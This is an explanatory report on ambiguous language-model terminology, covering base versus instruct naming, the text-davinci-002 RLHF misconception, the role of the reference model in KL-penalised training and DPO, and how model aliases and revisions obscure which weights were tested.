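A researcher who updates an old experiment by changing "2.5" to "3" in the model's name therefore switches from a base model to an assistant. The code still runs because both models accept and return text. The mistake will probably show up as a surprising result, such as a "base model" that refuses far more often than its predecessor. Alibaba released no Qwen3 base checkpoint with 32 billion weights, so there is no correct substitute at that size.

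Both conventions are reasonable. Qwen2.5 uses the plain name for the pre-trained network, since the assistant is made from it, while Qwen3 uses the plain name for the model most people will want and adds a label to the base model.

Later Qwen3 releases brought back "Instruct" with a narrower meaning. They include Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, both post-trained. "Instruct" had distinguished an assistant from a base model in Qwen2.5, but here, as in Olmo 3, it distinguishes a model that answers directly from one that first writes out its reasoning.

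### text-davinci-002 and the mode-collapse post

In January 2022 OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on its API. The main text of OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents these models as the result of RLHF. A footnote adds that the versions in the API use "a similar but slightly different training method", which the company promised to describe later. After the InstructGPT paper came out in March, the same name covered both the models in the paper, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the models available to customers, which it had trained with a slightly different method.

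On November 8, 2022, a researcher writing as Janus published a post about text-davinci-002 through Conjecture, an AI safety company. The post is now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse*, but its title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Janus used "mode collapse" to mean a drastic bias toward particular responses and patterns. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same noncommittal answer each time, often with more than 99% probability on each token. The older base model davinci gave varied answers.

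Random numbers made the effect easier to see. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Across different prompts, its favorite number usually received between 10% and 70% of the probability. The standard measure of such narrowing is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. An even spread over 101 integers has an entropy of 6.7 bits. If one number gets 70% and the others share the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 2.9 bits.

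Janus also tried to undo the collapse by raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random. Little changed at 1.4, and the text soon degenerated into nonsense at 1.9. Editing the middle of an answer often failed too, because the model returned to the same ending, sometimes word for word. These tests suggested that post-training had done more than sharpen the base model's existing tendencies, but they did not identify which kind of post-training was responsible.

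RLHF looked like a good explanation because pre-training rewards a model for spreading probability as widely as the data justify, whereas reinforcement learning can favor whichever response scores best. Janus also took the recurring endings as a sign that the model had been trained on whole outcomes rather than single tokens. The post gave examples from models that other researchers had optimized too far against a reward, including one that ended every story with a wedding party.

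Eleven days after publication, Janus posted a correction saying that "multiple credible sources" had told him or her that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. Janus changed the title and asked readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" wherever the post discussed this model's training, but the post's observations still stood.

### How the assumption spread

Janus could not remember how the belief had become an "unquestioned assumption", but suspected having taken the silence of people who might have known better as confirmation. No one had objected in dozens of conversations over several months. Others were making the same assumption on Twitter and in articles, and Janus apologized for helping perpetuate a "misinformation cascade".

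The shared name made it easy to conclude, mistakenly, that text-davinci-002 had gone through RLHF. OpenAI's own publications supported the statements that text-davinci-002 was an InstructGPT model and that InstructGPT models had gone through RLHF. But the first statement used "InstructGPT" in the sense OpenAI used for its API, and the second used it in the paper's sense, so the conclusion did not follow.

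OpenAI resolved the question in its model index for researchers. It listed text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 under a method named FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI instead trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the same distinction and refers readers to the index.

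A later forum post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, accuses the company of deceiving readers from the January 2022 announcement until the index appeared, which the post dates to October. One reply disputes the charge of lying but concedes that a reader could easily have taken text-davinci-002 for the paper's InstructGPT, and that OpenAI as an organization did little to correct this, though individual researchers did. The January footnote supports the reply because it disclosed a difference in method. But it didn't say what the difference was, and the main text gave readers good reason to think the models they were using came from RLHF.

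The October date is doubtful because Janus still treated the method as unknown in a correction on November 19, and a commenter below it then announced the index as newly released. Whichever date is right, for most of 2022 an outsider could not have looked up the method.

Outsiders also first learned from the index that text-davinci-002 belonged to a family called GPT-3.5 rather than to GPT-3. This affected the original post's comparison of text-davinci-002 with davinci, a GPT-3 base model. A footnote in *Mysteries of mode collapse* gives code-davinci-002 as the more likely parent and reports that code-davinci-002's random-number predictions usually resembled davinci's. Much of the comparison therefore still holds for random numbers, but a difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 on another trait, such as sycophancy, could come from either the parent or the fine-tuning.

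*Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct*, a February 2023 post, supports the new family tree. It compares how the models responded when asked to repeat an odd string. code-davinci-002 gave about 32% probability to each of two word fragments, "dis" and "dist". text-davinci-002 gave 99.99% to "dis" and text-davinci-003 gave 99.84% to "dist", while davinci gave each fragment less than 0.06%.

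| API name | Training |
|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 base model |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Probably SFT on demonstrations only |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 base model; parent of the next two |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | PPO against a reward model; earlier fine-tuning unspecified |
| davinci-002 | Later base model, a replacement for davinci and curie |

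The last name in the table caused another ambiguity. Scale AI shortened "text-davinci-002" to "davinci-002" in its 2022 comparison. OpenAI later gave that exact name to a separate model, which its *davinci-002* page describes as a base model with no instruction training. A reader who looks up Scale AI's shorthand in the current documentation will find the wrong kind of model.

The index is no longer on OpenAI's site, but an archived copy survives. OpenAI has also withdrawn the models. Its *GPT-4 API general availability* set their shutdown date as January 4, 2024 and listed gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for davinci-instruct-beta and all three text-davinci models. Anyone who switches to it gets another "instruct" model but can no longer test the difference between FeedME and PPO.

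### Testing RLHF against fine-tuning

A team at Conjecture ran that test while the models were still available. Its March 2023 follow-up compared the parent model code-davinci-002, the FeedME model text-davinci-002 and the PPO model text-davinci-003. The team measured the entropy of each model's next-token prediction when a prompt called for a random integer. The API did not return probabilities for every token, so the team also calculated how high the entropy could be if the model spread its probability evenly over all tokens other than the numbers 0 to 100.

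They used two prompts from Janus's post, one a question and answer and the other a conversation with an assistant. They added two prompts that imitated a Python session and a command line, formats unlike typical assistant training data. text-davinci-002 collapsed on both original prompts. text-davinci-003 did not share the preference for 97, and across the four prompts the parent model did not consistently have the highest entropy. On a fifth prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the parent had the lowest entropy. The team considered this weak evidence because text-davinci-002 tended not to answer with a number.

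The first version of this follow-up also made a lineage mistake by using davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that the parent was code-davinci-002, and the team added it. The general pattern held, but the most striking result, a prompt on which davinci had by far the lowest entropy, had no equally clear counterpart in code-davinci-002.

The team also returned to one of Janus's stories, about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator leave. Someone also left in six of the first ten continuations by davinci, the base model, while three fell into repetition and one did neither. The temperature was 0.3, which narrows any model's output, so this shows that the ending was likely for davinci, but not that davinci was as collapsed as text-davinci-002.

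The team suggested that RLHF might preserve variety because it penalizes divergence from a reference policy, which limits how far the entropy can fall. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The argument depends on which model is the reference. RLHF commonly starts from an SFT model, and if that model has already collapsed, staying close to it preserves the collapse.

One commenter had the opposite experience with poetry. text-davinci-003 kept producing the same cheerful rhyming verse, while text-davinci-002 changed topic and form when asked. The commenter suggested that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a model can have many choices at each word and still reach the same kind of ending every time, as in the wedding-party example. The researchers agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure, and said they had not meant to suggest the original observations were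 wrong. They later added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report contained an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

The odd-string test also counts against the opposite claim, that fine-tuning causes collapse and RLHF doesn't. Both assistants narrowed their parent's two likely fragments to one, with almost equal confidence. The test covers only one family of strange prompts, but so does the random-integer test. The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that text-davinci-002 collapsed on some prompts without RLHF as its final training method, and that RLHF did not produce the same collapse on the prompts where the team looked for it.

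The correction does not rule out an indirect role for RLHF. A commenter on Janus's update asked Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's InstructGPT team, which models had written the highly rated samples used in FeedME. Leike answered, "A mix of previously trained models", with probably very few samples from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF and had already collapsed, fine-tuning on their outputs could have copied the collapse into text-davinci-002, even though RLHF is not among that model's own listed training stages.

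The Conjecture team thought text-davinci-003 made it less likely that text-davinci-002 had inherited its collapse from an RLHF model's samples, since text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF and didn't have the collapse. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so it can't have written those samples, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company had trained the models that did. Settling the question would require the samples themselves, or at least the names and training methods of the models that wrote them.

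### Narrow and loose uses of "RLHF"

Whether text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF depends partly on the definition. In the narrow sense, RLHF is reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human judgments, which includes PPO in the InstructGPT paper but not FeedME. Some researchers use the term more loosely for any training that favors outputs people rated highly. In a forum discussion of the index, one participant argued that FeedME counts as reinforcement learning on this view, and another found that usage "super confusing".

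The mathematics gives the loose use some support. A basic reinforcement learning method changes the weights in the direction

E[r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x)],

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and the average runs over responses the model itself has written. Suppose the reward is 1 for a response rated 7 out of 7 and 0 for any other. Poor responses then drop out, and the update simply makes the top-rated ones more probable, just as SFT on those responses would.

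FeedME differs from this because it also trains on human demonstrations, and because its samples came from earlier models rather than the model in training. In reinforcement learning, a model that starts to favor 97 will write 97 more often, and those responses become the next training examples. Training on a fixed set of samples doesn't create this feedback loop. This matters for a study of mode collapse because the loop is one reason people expected reinforcement learning to narrow a model's output.

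The loose use of "RLHF" covers more than FeedME. Qwen2's "RLHF" is DPO, and the wedding-party model was trained with a reward for positive sentiment, which needn't involve anyone comparing responses. Rufus-Air fits the narrow definition only if human judgments went into its reward model. A claim that "RLHF causes mode collapse" could be about any of these methods, and evidence from one doesn't automatically apply to the rest.

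### Helpful-only models

"Helpful-only" is more informative than "instruct" because it describes what the training rewarded. The label appears in a 2022 Anthropic paper, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Helpful and harmless AI alignment training improves performance*. Anthropic used RLHF to train some models for both helpfulness and harmlessness and others for helpfulness only. A helpful-only model of this kind is a post-trained assistant that has learned to carry out requests but was not also rewarded for avoiding harm.

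Researchers who want a model without safety training can sometimes choose between a base model and a helpful-only model. Comparing the finished assistant with its base model measures the effect of all post-training. Comparing it with a helpful-only model comes closer to measuring the effect of the harmlessness training, provided that both started from the same checkpoint and were otherwise trained the same way. In that case, the two models are separate branches from that checkpoint, so the helpful-only model does not belong in a single sequence from "base" to "chat".

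A helpful-only model may still refuse some requests, because rewarding helpfulness doesn't necessarily remove every tendency to refuse already present in its base model. The label also doesn't specify how the model was trained. A developer could omit harmlessness data from the start, or train a finished assistant to stop refusing. A model made the second way may retain traces of its earlier safety training.

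## What "reference model" refers to

The term "reference model" means a model used as a point of comparison. It doesn't indicate a stage of training, as "base" and "instruct" loosely do. Nearly any checkpoint can serve as the reference model, and some training runs replace it every few hundred steps. In preference optimization and reinforcement learning, the reference model has an exact place in a formula, but the formula doesn't specify which weights to use.

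### The penalty and the implicit reward

RLHF usually maximizes a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x)).

Here x is a prompt and y a response. The policy π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it responds to x with y. The reference policy π_ref is a second model, usually one whose weights stay fixed. The reward r(x, y) is the score of the response, and E is the average over training prompts and over the policy's own responses to them. The number β, which is zero or larger, sets the price of moving away from the reference. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

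KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

which is zero if the two models give every response the same probability. It grows as the policy comes to favor responses that the reference would rarely write. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that a reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and that without the penalty the policy could settle on a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also ties the finished model to the reference, because the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). A response with zero probability under the reference therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward.

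DPO uses this relationship in the other direction. Given a policy and a reference, it is possible to work out the reward for which that policy would be ideal:

r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison of two responses to it. This is DPO's implicit reward. It measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference. A response can have a high implicit reward and still be unlikely, provided it was even less likely under the reference.

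### Checkpoints that serve as the reference

In preference optimization, the reference model is usually the SFT checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues use it when they have it, and otherwise fine-tune a model on the preferred responses as a substitute. They call π_ref the "base reference policy", although it is a fine-tuned model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the SFT reference as nearly universal in alignment work and contrasts it with the original form of PPO, which measured divergence from the policy's own previous version. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (August 2026) still gave the model "after SFT and before any RL" as the typical reference.

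Other papers call the reference a "base" model, meaning the model from which another is trained. *BFS-PO* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, describes it as the "base" reasoning model before reinforcement learning starts. That model may already have been through SFT.

R1-Zero's first reference model was presumably DeepSeek-V3-Base, the released base model it started from. According to a later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so for most of the run "the reference model" was an earlier version of R1-Zero. DeepSeek did this to give the policy room to explore while keeping training stable, since a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

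*Scaling Up RL* (2025), another reasoning recipe, replaces the reference model only when training runs into trouble. In one run the score on a coding test dropped sharply, and in others progress stalled while the divergence spiked. The researchers then copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's stored state. This reset brings the measured divergence to zero without changing the policy's weights.

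Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, made updates part of DPO itself. Their "hard" update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. Their "soft" update blends the two sets of weights at every step:

new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

With α at 0.6, one of the better settings, the original reference makes up only about 6% of the blend after three updates. The blended model need not match any checkpoint from the policy's training. On a summarization task with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, updating the reference improved DPO's win rate by 8.4%.

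Updating the reference model during training changes the goal of training as well as its stability. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a fixed reference keeps the search centered on the initial policy. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the penalty limits only how far the model moves in that round, and over many rounds the model can move arbitrarily far from the initial policy.

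Some methods measure divergence from the model that generated the current batch of responses. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) does this with an objective that looks just like the standard one, but states in a footnote that this "is not the usual KL regularization". *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead uses a moving average of the policy as the reference model.

Finally, setting β to zero removes the reference from training. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used reinforcement learning recipe, does this on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its initial distribution anyway. In their study of R1-Zero-like training, Liu, Chen and colleagues justify it by arguing that a program that checks answers, unlike a reward model, stays reliable when responses become unfamiliar. Dropping the reference also saves memory and computation.

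These arguments don't cover every setting. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, collapsed without a penalty when the reward arrived only at the end of a task. Those experiments trained models from scratch, so there was no SFT checkpoint to stay close to. Instead, the penalty was for moving away from the snapshot that had generated the responses, and it was meant to keep the policy near the data it was learning from.

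| Reference | Example | What the divergence measures |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | DPO, in Rafailov and colleagues | Change since SFT |
| Released base | Start of R1-Zero, presumably | Change since reinforcement learning began |
| Earlier version of the policy | Rest of R1-Zero; *Scaling Up RL* after a reset | Change since the last replacement |
| Blend of old reference and policy | Soft updates, in Gorbatovski and colleagues | Mostly the last few steps |
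| Model that wrote the current responses | *Target Policy Optimization* | Change since those responses |
| None (β = 0) | *DAPO* | No role in training |

### One policy at two distances

Suppose a policy agrees with the user's opinion 90% of the time. Its released base agrees 50% of the time and its SFT checkpoint 80%. If agreeing and disagreeing are the only two outcomes, the divergence from the base is

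0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats,

while the divergence from the SFT checkpoint is

0.9 log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.04 nats.

The same policy is ten times as far from one reference as from the other. Real measurements compare whole responses, which can also differ in wording and length, so the true divergences would be at least this large.

This affects any claim about how much a method changed a model. A report that preference optimization moved the policy by only 0.04 nats is correct if the change is measured from the SFT checkpoint. A reader who takes "the reference" to be the released base would conclude that the finished assistant behaves almost like a base model, even though its rate of disagreement has fallen from 50% to 10%. Adding the SFT checkpoint's divergence from the base, about 0.19 nats, still gives much less than the final policy's 0.37, because KL divergences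 between successive checkpoints don't simply add up.

Ettinger and colleagues report that the divergence of their 7B reasoner from "the reference policy" grew gradually during reinforcement learning. The reference is most likely the Think DPO checkpoint, where reinforcement learning began. If so, the reported divergence excludes everything the model learned in SFT and DPO.

Comparisons of methods at equal divergence can also mislead. They are meant to show which method gets better results for the same amount of change, so every method has to be measured from the same model. Suppose one team measures from an SFT checkpoint that agrees 80% of the time and another from a base model that agrees 50% of the time. At 0.04 nats, the first team's policy could agree 90% of the time and the second team's less than 65%. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring all their policies from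 the original SFT model, including those trained with a moving reference. Measured from its own moving reference, a policy trained with soft updates would have seemed hardly to have changed. At the same divergence from the SFT model, the policies with updated references scored higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4.

The divergence also depends on the order of the two models in the formula. In the example, the divergence from the base rises from 0.37 to 0.51 nats when the reference comes first.

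A small divergence from the reference model can be reassuring in safety research, but only if the reference model was safe. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions two possible kinds of reference policy. One is "a known safe policy". The other is the model that generated the preference data. Staying close to that model keeps the preference model accurate, but it is not evidence of safety.

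### Implicit rewards and preferences

An implicit reward can favor one response while the model usually gives the other. Suppose the SFT checkpoint agrees with the user 80% of the time and DPO lowers this to 70%. Relative to that checkpoint, disagreeing has become more likely, so it has the higher implicit reward, even though the policy still agrees in most cases. If the same policy's reward is computed against the base model, which agreed 50% of the time, agreeing has the higher reward instead.

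Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish reward accuracy from ranking accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Reward accuracy is how often the implicit reward is higher for the response people preferred. Ranking accuracy is how often the model gives that response the higher probability. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive responses drawn from the policy, not from its ratio to a reference.

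They also show how the reference carries over into the trained model. If a share a of raters prefers response A to response B, perfect training gives

π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) × (a/(1 − a))^(1/β).

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the response that disagrees with the user, and β is 1. With the same preference data, the ideal policy disagrees 70% of the time if the reference model is the base in the example, but only 37% of the time if it is the SFT checkpoint. A smaller β weakens the reference model's influence.

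Actual training falls well short of this ideal. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open assistant, ranked 54% of pairs correctly after adjustment for length, whereas perfect training would typically have reached about 98%. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking of two responses. A wrong ranking in a DPO model may therefore come from SFT or an earlier stage, and researchers need the actual reference checkpoint to find out.

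Researchers also use DPO models as judges, picking whichever of two responses has the higher implicit reward. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models, notes that this requires both the DPO model and its corresponding SFT reference. While building *RewardBench*, an earlier test, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) found that some developers had not clearly documented whether their reference was a base model or an SFT model. They warned that this could make the benchmark results unclear. Their examples were Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models, whose documentation said only that they were "trained with DPO".

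When Lambert and colleagues used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to roughly that of random guessing. Leaving out the reference did less harm, lowering average scores by 4.5 to 18 points. The Qwen chat models were unusual. Without the reference, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat gained 35.8 points on ordinary chat comparisons and lost 29.9 on hard ones. A mismatched reference might explain this pattern, but so might other differences between the models.

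*RM-Bench* (2024) also found a significant drop without the reference, in DPO models whose reference was Tülu 2 13B. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) found no consistent harm from omitting the reference, either in training or when choosing among responses. Its reference was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant that may already have been good at telling sound reasoning steps from poor ones. The effect of omitting the reference thus depends partly on which model it is.

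Some researchers use a substitute value when the reference model is unavailable. *Reward Auditor* (2025), for example, sets the reference probability to 1. The score then depends only on the response's probability under the policy, which penalizes long responses because each additional token lowers that probability. Two studies can therefore report different quantities as "DPO rewards" for the same model if one uses the actual reference model and the other uses this convention.

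Lambert and colleagues document an ambiguity in the term "reference model" that does measurable harm. Janus published a false conclusion because of the name "InstructGPT", but Lambert and colleagues don't identify anyone who did so because of "reference model".

### Other senses

Lambert and colleagues also use "reference model" for the fixed opponent in a win-rate test, in which a judge compares the opponent's answers with those of the model under test. The two models need not share a lineage, and a researcher could learn little about training from a divergence between them.

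In data selection, a reference model scores candidate training text to help developers decide what to keep. Such a model, like the Gemma model that Ettinger and colleagues tested, can influence the training data of a model that isn't derived from it.

Membership-inference tests try to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In these tests, the reference model shows how predictable the text is in general. If the tested model predicts the text far better than the reference model does, the tested model may have been trained on it. The parent model can be a good reference for detecting fine-tuning data, but a poor one for detecting pre-training data, because it was trained on the same pre-training text.

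In interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, "reference model" can mean any model that researchers compare another model with. It may be the other model's parent, a sibling from the same base, or a separately trained network. A difference in activations is evidence about fine-tuning only if the reference is the checkpoint where the fine-tuning started.

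## Model names that do not identify one set of weights

Two versions of a model can come from the same training stage and still behave differently, because developers often update a finished assistant and keep its name. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the versioning problem. Researchers who study a named model assume that its past outputs are evidence about any later model with the same name. The paper cites a test in which models had to identify prime numbers. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, performance on this test changed by as much as 60%. Readers of a study that mentioned only "GPT-4" could not have told which result to expect.

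### Aliases, snapshots and revisions

An alias is a name that a provider can point to different models over time. In November 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo was an alias for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, and OpenAI planned to switch it to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 on December 11. *Gpt-3.5/4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces the announcement. After the switch, an unchanged program that requested gpt-3.5-turbo would get a different model.

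A dated snapshot, such as gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 from June 13, 2023, is a fixed version of a model. OpenAI tells customers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model". Customers have to trust the company on this, since they can't inspect the weights.

An alias need not point to the newest snapshot. In *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, another forum thread, a user complained that gpt-4o still didn't point to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which was then six months old. The date of an experiment is therefore not enough to identify the snapshot behind an alias.

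On Hugging Face, the closest equivalent of a snapshot is a revision. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas et al., 2024) explains that each repository keeps its history as a series of commits, or recorded sets of changes. The owner can mark a commit with a tag such as "v1.0". Git, the version-control software that Hugging Face uses, computes each commit's identifier from its contents, so the identifier can't later refer to different weights. The repository name alone works more like an alias, because users normally get the latest revision.

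*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), an engineering study, shows that a precise record can fit on one line of a table. For each of 15 models, the table lists the repository, the first seven characters of the commit identifier, the numerical format and the download date. Twelve of the repositories belong to Unsloth, a company that republishes other developers' models in converted form. For those models, the commit identifies Unsloth's copy exactly, but not the revision of the original model that Unsloth converted.

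A pre-release checkpoint is one that a developer tests before finishing the public version. It may have a precise name, but outsiders usually can't load it.

| Identifier | Example | Does it fix the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | gpt-3.5-turbo | No |
| Dated snapshot | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Repository name | unsloth/Qwen3-4B-GGUF | No |
| Tag | v1.0 | Yes, unless the owner moves it |
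| Revision | Commit 22c9fc8 of that repository | Yes |
| Pre-release checkpoint | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Yes, but only the developer can check |

A revision also specifies the versions of the other files in the repository. Castaño and colleagues give the example of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose history includes changes to the documentation, configuration and tokenizer. Two revisions can therefore have identical weights but behave differently, or differ only in their documentation.

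### Changes on Hugging Face

Version numbers are rare in the names of open models. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that only 3,471 of their names, or 6.64%, contained a "v" followed by a number. The search missed names such as ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1, which has a version number but no "v" directly before it, so the true share of names with version numbers is somewhat higher.

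Ajibode and colleagues sampled 384 model names and sorted their parts by hand into 12 types, such as parent model, size, task and version. They found 148 different combinations of these types. The most common, at 18% of the sample, was a single invented word alone. The sample covered fewer than 1% of the models, so the full collection probably contains more combinations.

The study's best-known figure, that 40.87% of changes to weight files do not appear in version names or documentation, is a mistake in the abstract. In the results, 40.87% is the share of all 1,282,874 file changes that were to weight files, or about 524,000 changes. Ajibode and colleagues compare those 524,000 changes with the 3,471 version numbers and conclude that names reflect only 0.66% of changes to weights.

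Even the corrected figure can mislead, because it compares a number of models with a number of file changes. A large model's weights are usually split across several files, so one update can count as many changes. Models stored in PyTorch's own file format averaged 32 changes each, which looks more like repeated saving during training than 32 releases. The count shows that weights often change without a new name, but not how often they changed after someone had published results on them.

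A version number doesn't indicate how much has changed. Ajibode and colleagues compared whole-number versions such as v2 with intermediate ones such as v1.1 and found no significant difference in the kinds of changes behind them. Release tags are also rare. Castaño and colleagues counted about 1,200 releases among more than 50,000 models, so at most about 2% of the models had one.

In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023) surveyed 108 Hugging Face users and used GPT-4 to analyze 14,296 model names. About 48% of the users wanted a version in the name, but only 11% of the names had one. The 11% is higher than the share Ajibode and colleagues found, perhaps because Jiang and colleagues included only models with over 50 downloads and did not rely on searching for "v" to identify versions.

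The users Jiang and colleagues surveyed disagreed about which changes call for a new model name rather than another suffix. Of these users, 40% said a modified training regime was enough, and 29% said a different training dataset was. Respondents could skip questions, so these shares may be too low.

All these counts are now old. In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted over 1.6 million models by April 2025.

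### OpenAI's rule and its exceptions

Users of a closed model can't look up its commits, so they depend on the provider's naming policy. In June 2025, after OpenAI cut the price of its reasoning model o3, Ted Sanders, a research manager at the company, said that the weights were the same and that OpenAI had not compressed them (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new name. Silent changes would annoy API customers, he said, "so we never do this". He named one exception, chatgpt-4o-latest.

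OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, but it still changes the models behind other names. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated chat-latest on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. If one team tested chat-latest in July and another in early December, three updates would separate their experiments. OpenAI also changed its rule for choosing the model. In June, chat-latest pointed to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, but by August it pointed to the newest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers.

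OpenAI calls chat-latest a "snapshot", a word it also uses for a version that customers can lock in. A paper could therefore follow OpenAI's usage and report testing "the chat-latest snapshot" without identifying any weights. In *Feature Request*, a forum user asked for a dated version of an earlier alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, whose behavior would not change after researchers published results on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives July 23, 2026 as that alias's shutdown date and lists no dated version beside it.

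A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same, possibly without any change to its weights. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded the models' understanding of images, and advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. Image encoding can be a separate step from the language model, so the fix may not have broken the rule Sanders described. Image results from before and after the fix would still have differed. Michaelov and colleagues list other parts of a product that can change its behavior, including hidden system prompts, output filters, hardware and numerical precision. Researchers therefore need to record the date of a test as well as the snapshot.

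One set of weights can also have several names. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Differentiation 101*, describes o3-pro as "the same underlying model" as o3 with more time to reason. A researcher who reported a trait in both as a finding about two models would be counting one set of weights twice. OpenAI has since made this distinction a setting, and in August 2026 its recommended replacement for o3-pro was GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasoning mode set to "pro". The name "GPT-5.6" was ambiguous too, because it was both the name of a family of three models and an alias for one of them, Sol.

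Readers can also mistake two models for one when their names are similar, such as the assistant text-davinci-002 and the later base model davinci-002. OpenAI made such mix-ups easier by recommending different kinds of replacements for its old base models: davinci-002 for davinci, but gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for code-davinci-002. Someone who had compared davinci with code-davinci-002 and followed this advice would have ended up comparing a base model with an assistant.

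### Safety tests on earlier checkpoints

Safety test results can inform the decision to release a model only if they arrive before the release. Testing takes time, and the developer may keep training the model in the meantime. The released checkpoint can then differ from the tested one even though both have the same product name.

This led to a dispute over OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. OpenAI (2024) published the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, a report on the model's safety tests, on December 5. The title was already ambiguous because OpenAI had published an o1 system card in September with the weaker models o1-preview and o1-mini. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that the December card's data, apart from the reports by outside testers, did not reflect the model OpenAI had released. He also thought o1's scores on many of the dangerous-capability tests were unreasonably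 low.

The web version of the card lists two tested checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI said that later versions kept the same base model but followed instructions and formats better after small post-training improvements. It judged that its earlier frontier testing for severe risks still applied, but warned that the production model's scores might vary slightly with the final parameters and the system prompt.

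Mowshowitz's title overstates the case if it means that no test used a released version, since one of the two checkpoints was released. His concern about the tests for dangerous capabilities is better founded. If the earlier checkpoint lost points for answers in the wrong format, better format-following could have raised its scores.

Post-training alone can change safety results considerably, so an unchanged base model is only limited evidence that earlier results still hold. For example, Olmo 3's 32B Think model gained almost 15 points on safety tests within a single reinforcement learning run. The changes to o1 may have been much smaller.

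An OpenAI engineer known as Roon attributed the mismatch to rapid progress, which meant the company had to write such cards more often. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the comment. This may explain why OpenAI tested an earlier checkpoint, but it isn't evidence that the results apply to the released one.

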